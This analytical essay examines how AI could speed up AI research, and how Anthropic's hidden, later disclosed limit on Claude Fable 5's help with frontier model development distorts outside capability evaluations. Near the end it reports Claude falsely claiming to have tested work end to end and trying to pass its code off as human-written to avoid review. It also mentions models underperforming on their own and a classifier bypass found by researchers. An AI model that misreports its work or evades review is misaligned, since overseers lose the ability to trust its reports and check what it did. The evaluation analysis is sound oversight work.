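Computer engineers have a rule for how much a partial improvement helps, known as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share $p$ of the work by a factor of $s$ and the rest not at all, the whole goes faster by

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI does 80% of the work a hundred times as fast, the work as a whole goes only about 4.8 times as fast, because the other 20% takes as long as before. Making the AI another ten times faster at the same 80% would raise the overall speedup to just under 5 times.

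A model that takes over part of the remaining 20% helps much more.

| Share of work that AI does 100 times as fast | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 3.3 |
| 80% | 4.8 |
| 90% | 9.2 |
| 95% | 16.8 |
| 99% | 50.3 |

Raising the share of the work that models do a hundred times as fast from 60% to 70% adds 0.8 to the overall speed-up, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 4.4. If successive models each took over another tenth of the work, each would therefore add more to the speed-up than the one before. Once models do 80% of the work a hundred times as fast, a new model that only doubled the speed of the remaining 20% would make the whole go about 9.3 times as fast.

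A benchmark of tasks that AI already does well can't measure how much a model would speed up research. A large improvement on such tasks may add almost nothing to the pace of research, while getting somewhat better at choosing experiments could double the pace with little change in the model's scores. The work that people still do is probably also the hardest to hand over, as agents' poor judgement in open-ended research suggests. Naam notes that in Anthropic's chart, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously. We don't know how much of the total time people's part of those tasks takes.

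Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but laboratories can change it. Kwa considers the case in which work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, even instant coding could then at most double the amount of useful code, because researchers would spend all their time on the other work. Anthropic's code output has grown eightfold, so either coding used to take nearly all the time, or the company now writes more code for each unit of other work. Some of the extra code may be of little use. One commenter on Kwa's note described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

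The same arithmetic applies to the parts of an AI system. Suppose the compute needed to train a model is the sum of what two processes use, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress is fast at first, but it slows as the other process comes to account for nearly all the compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect code can at most double its speed.

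They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making models cheaper to run, and less with designing new network architectures. The acceleration at Anthropic could be a temporary burst from easily checked work, which would fade unless later models also improved the slower parts. A breakdown of recent gains by type of improvement would help test this. If the gains were spreading to parts of training that AI did not help with a year ago, that would be better evidence of a lasting feedback loop than another rise in the overall score.

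### Can research labour replace computing power?

Researchers who come up with ideas faster still need chips to test them. The importance of this bottleneck depends on how easily a laboratory can make up for a shortage of computing power with more thought. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Let $L$ be research labour, $E$ computing power for experiments and $R$ the resulting research effort. If both inputs have equal weight, a standard formula is

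$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Suppose AI raises research labour while computing power stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution ($\sigma$) | Research effort with 10% more labour | Research effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +4.8% | 2.0 times |
| 1 | +4.9% | 10 times |
| 2 | +4.9% | 30 times |

A small increase in labour has almost the same effect in every case. Depending on the case, a hundredfold increase either doubles research effort, which then cannot grow further, or multiplies it by thirty, with further growth still possible. A laboratory could therefore measure the effect of today's models accurately and still not know what effect much more capable ones would have.

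In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate $\sigma$ from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. One problem is that nobody knows whether experiments must grow as frontier models grow. If they must, a fixed stock of chips supports fewer useful experiments each year, even if each computation does more.

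Eth and Davidson argue that abundant AI labour would find ways around the shortage of computing power. It could catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop a run as soon as the answer is clear. It could also concentrate on improving scaffolds and prompts, which takes relatively little computing power. More efficient algorithms would also allow larger experiments on the same hardware. With enough improvement, a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3. But Eth and Davidson concede that experiments of that size might reveal little about a far larger frontier model.

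These are mostly arguments about what very capable AI could do, and the evidence from current agents is less encouraging. In METR's tests on the nanoGPT speedrun, agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. According to Cunningham and colleagues, returns to spending on agents fell much faster than returns to spending on people. They compare agents to apple pickers who soon take all the fruit they can reach. A taller picker would reach more, so the result doesn't show where a better model would level off.

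AI labour also needs chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is probably still small compared with other research costs. If it keeps growing, agents will compete for chips with the experiments they propose. METR tentatively found no such bottleneck at Anthropic, but Anthropic keeps buying chips, so the finding doesn't show what would happen with a fixed supply.

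A laboratory could measure $\sigma$ directly by giving randomly chosen teams more researchers, more computing power or both. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper methods, such as using AI labour instead of people in the experiment, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much labour and with twice as much computing power. The laboratory would have to repeat the experiment with each new model to learn how $\sigma$ changes with capability.

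Training time may be a harder limit than the number of experiments. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time for each round of the loop rapidly approaches zero. In the accelerating case of the toy model, the fourth doubling takes less than a month, so the eight-month explosion can't happen if a new model takes at least a month to train. With $r$ above 1, each monthly round could still bring a larger improvement than the last, so capability could grow faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite.

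### Do discoveries on small models hold on large ones?

Laboratories save computing power by testing ideas on small models first. If these tests reliably predicted results on large models, a shortage of chips would matter much less. Eth and Davidson find GPT-4 encouraging because OpenAI accurately predicted some of its properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But OpenAI was predicting how well one training recipe would work at a larger scale. A researcher choosing between two recipes needs to know which will work better on a large model, and that may not be the one that works better on a small model.

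Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated that pretraining algorithms had improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Over five years, those rates would compound to gains of about 8 times and 98 times, respectively. An agent that could test only on small models would have missed much of the value of these improvements, and might have discarded some of them.

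An extreme version of this pattern shows what it could do to the feedback loop. Let $A$ be the quality of the algorithms and $T$ the training compute, and suppose that capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

If $T$ is 10, raising $A$ from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100, but raising $A$ further to 50 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. A loop that runs on software alone would speed up progress for a while and then stop, however good its researchers were.

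Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the past may be a poor guide here. Researchers may have found methods that favour large models because they were looking for them as their computing power grew. If the supply of chips stopped growing, people or agents might look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. We can't tell from historical data how many such methods there are to find.

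There is very little public evidence on whether methods discovered by agents work at larger scale. The method that Anthropic's agents found for supervising stronger models did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The Muon optimiser, which people invented, did transfer from the nanoGPT speedrun to large models. These two cases don't show that people's discoveries transfer better, because Muon is well known for having succeeded, whereas Anthropic reported its agents' result even though it was disappointing.

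What a laboratory gains by testing more ideas also depends on how well small tests predict large results. Suppose the ideas' effects on large models follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The laboratory tries every idea on a small model and keeps the best. If $c$ is the correlation between small-model and large-model results, the expected gain on the large model, in points, is $c$ times the best idea's expected small-model score, measured in standard deviations.

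| Ideas tested | Gain with $c = 0.5$ (points) | Gain with $c = 1$ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

If results on small models have a correlation of 0.5 with results on large ones, testing a hundred times as many ideas roughly doubles the gain. A laboratory that tested only ten ideas, but could predict perfectly which would work on a large model, would do almost as well. More capable agents could therefore strengthen the loop a great deal by learning to predict what happens at scale. If they only run more small experiments, each extra experiment will add less, and the correlation may fall as frontier models grow and the small ones stay the same size.

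## What deliberate restrictions do to the evidence

A laboratory can study its feedback loop using its best model without restrictions, but outsiders have to test the version on sale. In June 2026, Anthropic began selling a model that it had deliberately weakened for some kinds of AI research. If such a model does badly on that work, testers can infer little from the result about what the underlying network can do. Under Anthropic's original policy, they would not have known when the limit was active.

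### The case of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations, mainly cyberdefenders. Both are the same trained network with different safeguards. Programs called classifiers checked requests to Fable 5 and passed risky ones about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. They also passed on suspected attempts at distillation, which means using one model's outputs to train a competing model. The user saw a notice each time.

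Anthropic also limited the models' help with developing frontier language models. The launch post did not mention this limit, which Anthropic described only in its 319-page *System Card* (2026) for the two models. The company has since replaced the passage, but the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes it at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The limit applied to tasks such as building the systems that prepare and run a model's main training, connecting many machines for that training, or designing AI chips.

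Anthropic's reason was that Claude might speed up AI development as a whole. It worried most about helping developers whose models would be as risky as its own, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It said it was unsure how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but it expected some developers to ignore the ban.

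Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and Anthropic would not tell the user. The company named three possible methods: modifying the prompt before the model receives it, using steering vectors (which push the network's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs), or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which changes behaviour by training a small number of parameters). Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic as expecting the model to behave almost as usual otherwise.

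Researchers objected to the policy within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that laboratories use safety to justify monopoly.

Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to make the limit visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes the company's explanation for hiding it. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let the company release the model sooner and with few false alarms. Anthropic now called hiding the limit "the wrong tradeoff".

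The restriction itself stayed. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic also cited national security, saying it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips. He describes the original limit as a silent switch to a weaker model, but Anthropic had written that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model. This difference matters when interpreting a test, because a switch would mean that the results came from another model, whereas the original policy weakened Fable 5 itself.

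It is less clear which restrictions applied to Mythos 5. Anthropic ran its own tests of Mythos 5 without safeguards to measure its underlying ability. Approved customers got exemptions by subject. The launch post lists one for cybersecurity and a planned one for biology and chemistry, but none for language-model development, so a researcher with approved access couldn't assume that the limit on AI research was gone.

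The same doubt applies to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September. In the summary of their *System Card* (2026), Anthropic gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted fields but doesn't say whether AI development is another. It again tested Mythos without safeguards, while vetted customers get a version with only some of them relaxed.

### How much a limit can change a score

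Anthropic published one comparison that shows the effect of a visible limit. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safeguard stopped it and Opus 4.8 finished the task.

Switching models in a fifth of the trials thus removed about 70% of the network's lead over Opus 4.8. If the flagged tasks had been typical, the expected score would have been higher:

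$$0.791 \times 88.0 + 0.209 \times 82.7 \approx 86.9$$

The missing 2.6 points could be chance, or the flagged tasks may have been the ones where the newer network was furthest ahead, or Opus 4.8 may have struggled to continue work that another model had begun. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, so the safeguards made almost no difference there, and no single correction would turn a restricted score into an unrestricted one.

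The Terminal-Bench result also shows that a restriction can affect a small share of ordinary traffic but a much larger share of a test. Anthropic reported that its safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions, yet they stopped more than four times that share of the benchmark trials. A limit on language-model development could affect 0.03% of all traffic and still affect every task in a test of whether Claude can build a pretraining system.

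The measured score also depends on how the tester connects to the model. Suppose the unrestricted model would solve 60% of a set of tasks and its fallback 40%, and the classifier flags a fifth of the tasks, which are no harder than the rest. A tester using an app, where the fallback answers the flagged tasks, would report 56%, while a tester whose software counts refusals as failures would report 48% under the same model name.

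The error could be larger on Anthropic's training-code test. The company reran the test for its recent models in June, and Mythos 5 made the code about 70 times as fast, compared with 61 times for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview and 33 times for Opus 4.8. The code trains only a small model, so the classifier might well not flag it. But if it flagged the first request, an outsider testing Fable 5 would be testing Opus 4.8 instead, and the newest network would appear to achieve only a little over half of its predecessor's speedup.

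Successes under these restrictions, such as Fable 5's record in the image-classifier speedrun, still count as evidence. When the system visibly falls back to an older model, evaluators need to check whether that model produced the winning answer.

Kirgis and colleagues wrote that they "could not test Anthropic's strongest model" in their shadow evaluations because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. They were seeking access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 for later experiments. Their paper came out in August, two months after the limit became visible, so disclosure alone had not solved their problem.

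The limit might never have affected Kirgis and colleagues' two questions, which were about language-model personalities and an alarm for predictions from tables. Anthropic says its classifiers narrowly target frontier development and should not affect most AI research. With a visible limit, the team could run the experiment and count the flagged requests, but a hidden one would have left them unable to tell whether a paper was rejected because of the model's poor judgement or because the model had been deliberately weakened. Fable 5 did badly when they used it to revise their agents' set-up. The limit probably didn't cover that task, but under the original policy they could not have checked.

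### False plateaus and false thresholds

A hidden limit can also distort a trend across several models. For example, ability might rise by the same amount with each generation while the developer secretly halves the second model's success rate.

| Generation | Success without limits (%) | Success that outsiders measure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 40 |
| Second | 50 | 25 |
| Third | 60 | 60 |

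After two generations, an outsider would conclude that progress had stopped or reversed. After the third, the 35-point gain would look like a capability threshold, but the developer's policy would have caused both patterns.

Visible limits cause a milder version of this problem when developers keep changing them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company added a new cybersecurity classifier at the end of June, after Amazon researchers found a way around the old one. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic later gave Fable 5.1 safeguards that raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. If Fable 5.1 does better than Fable 5 on a coding benchmark, part of the gain may come from fewer interruptions. Testers comparing the two should record the date and number of flagged requests for each run, along with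 the model's name.

### Blocked, suppressed or never learned

A model's failure can mean different things depending on how the developer restricted it. Blocking access to a model does not change its abilities. The most extreme case came on 12 June, when the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Nobody could test it during the suspension, but that was no reason to think it had become less capable.

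Routing a request to an older model is the same kind of limit on a smaller scale. If testers can see which requests the developer blocked, they can bound the score the model would have had without the limit. Suppose a classifier blocks 21 of 100 tasks and the model solves 70 of the other 79. Without the limit, it would have solved between 70 and 91 of the 100, provided the limit did not affect the other 79. The testers could instead leave out the blocked tasks and report 89%, but that figure would apply only to the kind of work the developer allows. If the blocked tasks are the ones that matter for self-improvement, testers learn little about self-improvement from the other 79.

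Suppression makes the network itself perform worse, as the original Fable 5 limit did. The ability probably remains, and if the developer suppresses it only while the model runs, switching off the intervention should restore it. Meanwhile, a tester who sees only the output could reasonably mistake the failures for ordinary incompetence. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of its hidden limit caused repeated reasoning failures.

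A tester who has access to a model's parameters can check for a suppressed ability by training the model further. If a little training restores a high score, the ability was probably present all along. This isn't conclusive, because a model can also learn something new quickly, as Llama did with the habits it needed for Countdown. Outsiders usually can't run this test on closed models such as Claude. A model may also underperform of its own accord, even if its developer hasn't restricted it.

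A developer can instead remove material before training, so the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data from which they had filtered out text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on such text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had typically failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

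If a model trained on filtered data fails, the failure is good evidence that this model lacks the knowledge, but it is poor evidence about the next model, because the developer could leave the same text in. It also doesn't show what an agent built on the filtered model could do. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that their models could use the missing information when it was in the prompt, so a scaffold with web search could undo part of the restriction.

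It is also unclear how well filtering would work for AI research. *Deep Ignorance* tested it on a fairly distinct body of biological knowledge. Building a training system draws on programming, mathematics and knowledge of computer hardware, and removing all of that would probably ruin the model for ordinary customers. Developers are therefore more likely to use blocking or suppression to limit self-improvement. Both leave the developer with an unrestricted model that is more capable than outsiders' tests suggest.

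### Who the limit slows down

If Fable 5 helps a less careful laboratory train its next model, Anthropic's safeguards won't make that model safe. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends the restriction on these grounds and adds that even a partly competitive motive would be legitimate. It also calls the hidden version of the restriction a serious mistake.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, thought Anthropic had restricted the wrong people. In a thread that Willison (2026) quotes, he argued that a company wanting to slow recursive self-improvement should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He said Anthropic was doing the opposite, so the frontier would keep advancing and the leading company would gain power over everyone else. Howard himself wanted to open self-improvement up to as many people as possible, not slow it down.

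Howard's proposal would work only if it bound every company that took the lead. Suppose Anthropic stopped using its best model for research and a rival used that same model to build a better one. The frontier would advance, and the rival would then have to stop using its new model for research. But Howard's criticism of Anthropic doesn't depend on his proposal, because a limit that applies only to customers can slow other developers but not the company that imposes it.

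The limit's effect on other developers' progress is also uncertain. On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's own agent software, less than one point behind Fable 5 and about five behind Mythos 5. A rival with a model that good loses little if Anthropic refuses to help. The limit should matter more to organisations that have enough chips to train a large model but no comparable model to help them.

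It also matters to researchers outside the large companies who study how to build models. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, accepted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that few users were affected, but he considered them important to safety because they spread knowledge of AI beyond a handful of laboratories. He wrote that after the hidden limit he could not trust the best model in his own field. He also asked why Anthropic had used visible classifiers for biology and cybersecurity but not for AI research. When Anthropic adopted a visible classifier for AI research, he welcomed the change but thought the damage to trust remained.

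Willison welcomed the end of the hidden limit but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. He thought the reasoning about recursive self-improvement still sounded like science fiction. That objection is weaker now that METR's November assessment has attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but his objection to secretly degraded answers doesn't depend on whether self-improvement is near.

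The restriction alone is not enough to tell whether safety or competition was the main motive, because either would lead a company to refuse help to rivals while using the model itself. How the company treats people who are not rivals is better evidence. Academic evaluators pose little competitive threat, and giving them an unrestricted model would answer much of the complaint about lost scrutiny. Anthropic would still decide who counts as an evaluator, so this would not address the concentration of power.

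### Disclosure, access and published results

Disclosing a limit is the easiest remedy, and it lets testers mark the affected results instead of misreading them. But Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms once the limit became visible, because the new classifiers had to withstand people looking for gaps. A broad visible limit could therefore spoil more trials than a narrow hidden one. The visible limit is still better for research, because a tester can report 20 blocked trials as missing but would unknowingly count two secretly weakened ones as failures in the average.

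Access to the unrestricted model would recover the missing trials. METR had access to Mythos 5 before its release and ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally beat an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

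Public tests of Fable 5 might have missed some of those successes. The model could also have made the same poor choices in those tests for a different reason, so evaluators need to know exactly which model they have received and which limits apply to it. Because Anthropic grants exemptions by subject, a team that gets Mythos 5 for cybersecurity should ask whether the limit on language-model development has also been lifted.

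At the end of June, Anthropic committed to giving designated US government partners earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its staff will work alongside the government's evaluators. This may help governments judge the risks, but it doesn't help Kirgis and colleagues, and gives the public new evidence only if the evaluators can publish what they find.

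Outsiders learned from Anthropic's published internal results that the unrestricted model had passed the company's thresholds for top human performance on all but one of its automated research tasks. They also learned of failures in daily work that a benchmark would be unlikely to reveal. Claude once said it had tested its work from end to end when it had not, and another time it tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review.

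Readers have to trust the company's measurements, though. In June, Anthropic found that earlier runs of its training-code test had used different types of processor, which affected the speed-ups. On a fixed processor, Claude Sonnet 4.6's speed-up rose 59%, from 22 times to 36 times. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but outsiders could not realistically have found the error.

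Readers may also need to question the company's interpretation. In June, Anthropic took Mythos 5's AECI score as evidence against compounding acceleration, because the model was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been. METR later concluded from the scores of newer unreleased models that progress had accelerated. Anthropic's interpretation was reasonable given the models it had then, but outsiders had no independent measurements of the unrestricted network that they could use to challenge it.

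A developer could make test results from restricted models much easier to interpret by publishing paired scores, as Anthropic did for Terminal-Bench. The developer would run the unrestricted model and the public version on the same AI research tasks, with the same scaffold and budget, and report how many requests its safeguards flagged. An independent evaluator could then repeat a random sample of the unrestricted runs. Other researchers would know how far to trust their own tests of the public version, without the developer having to give everyone the unrestricted model.
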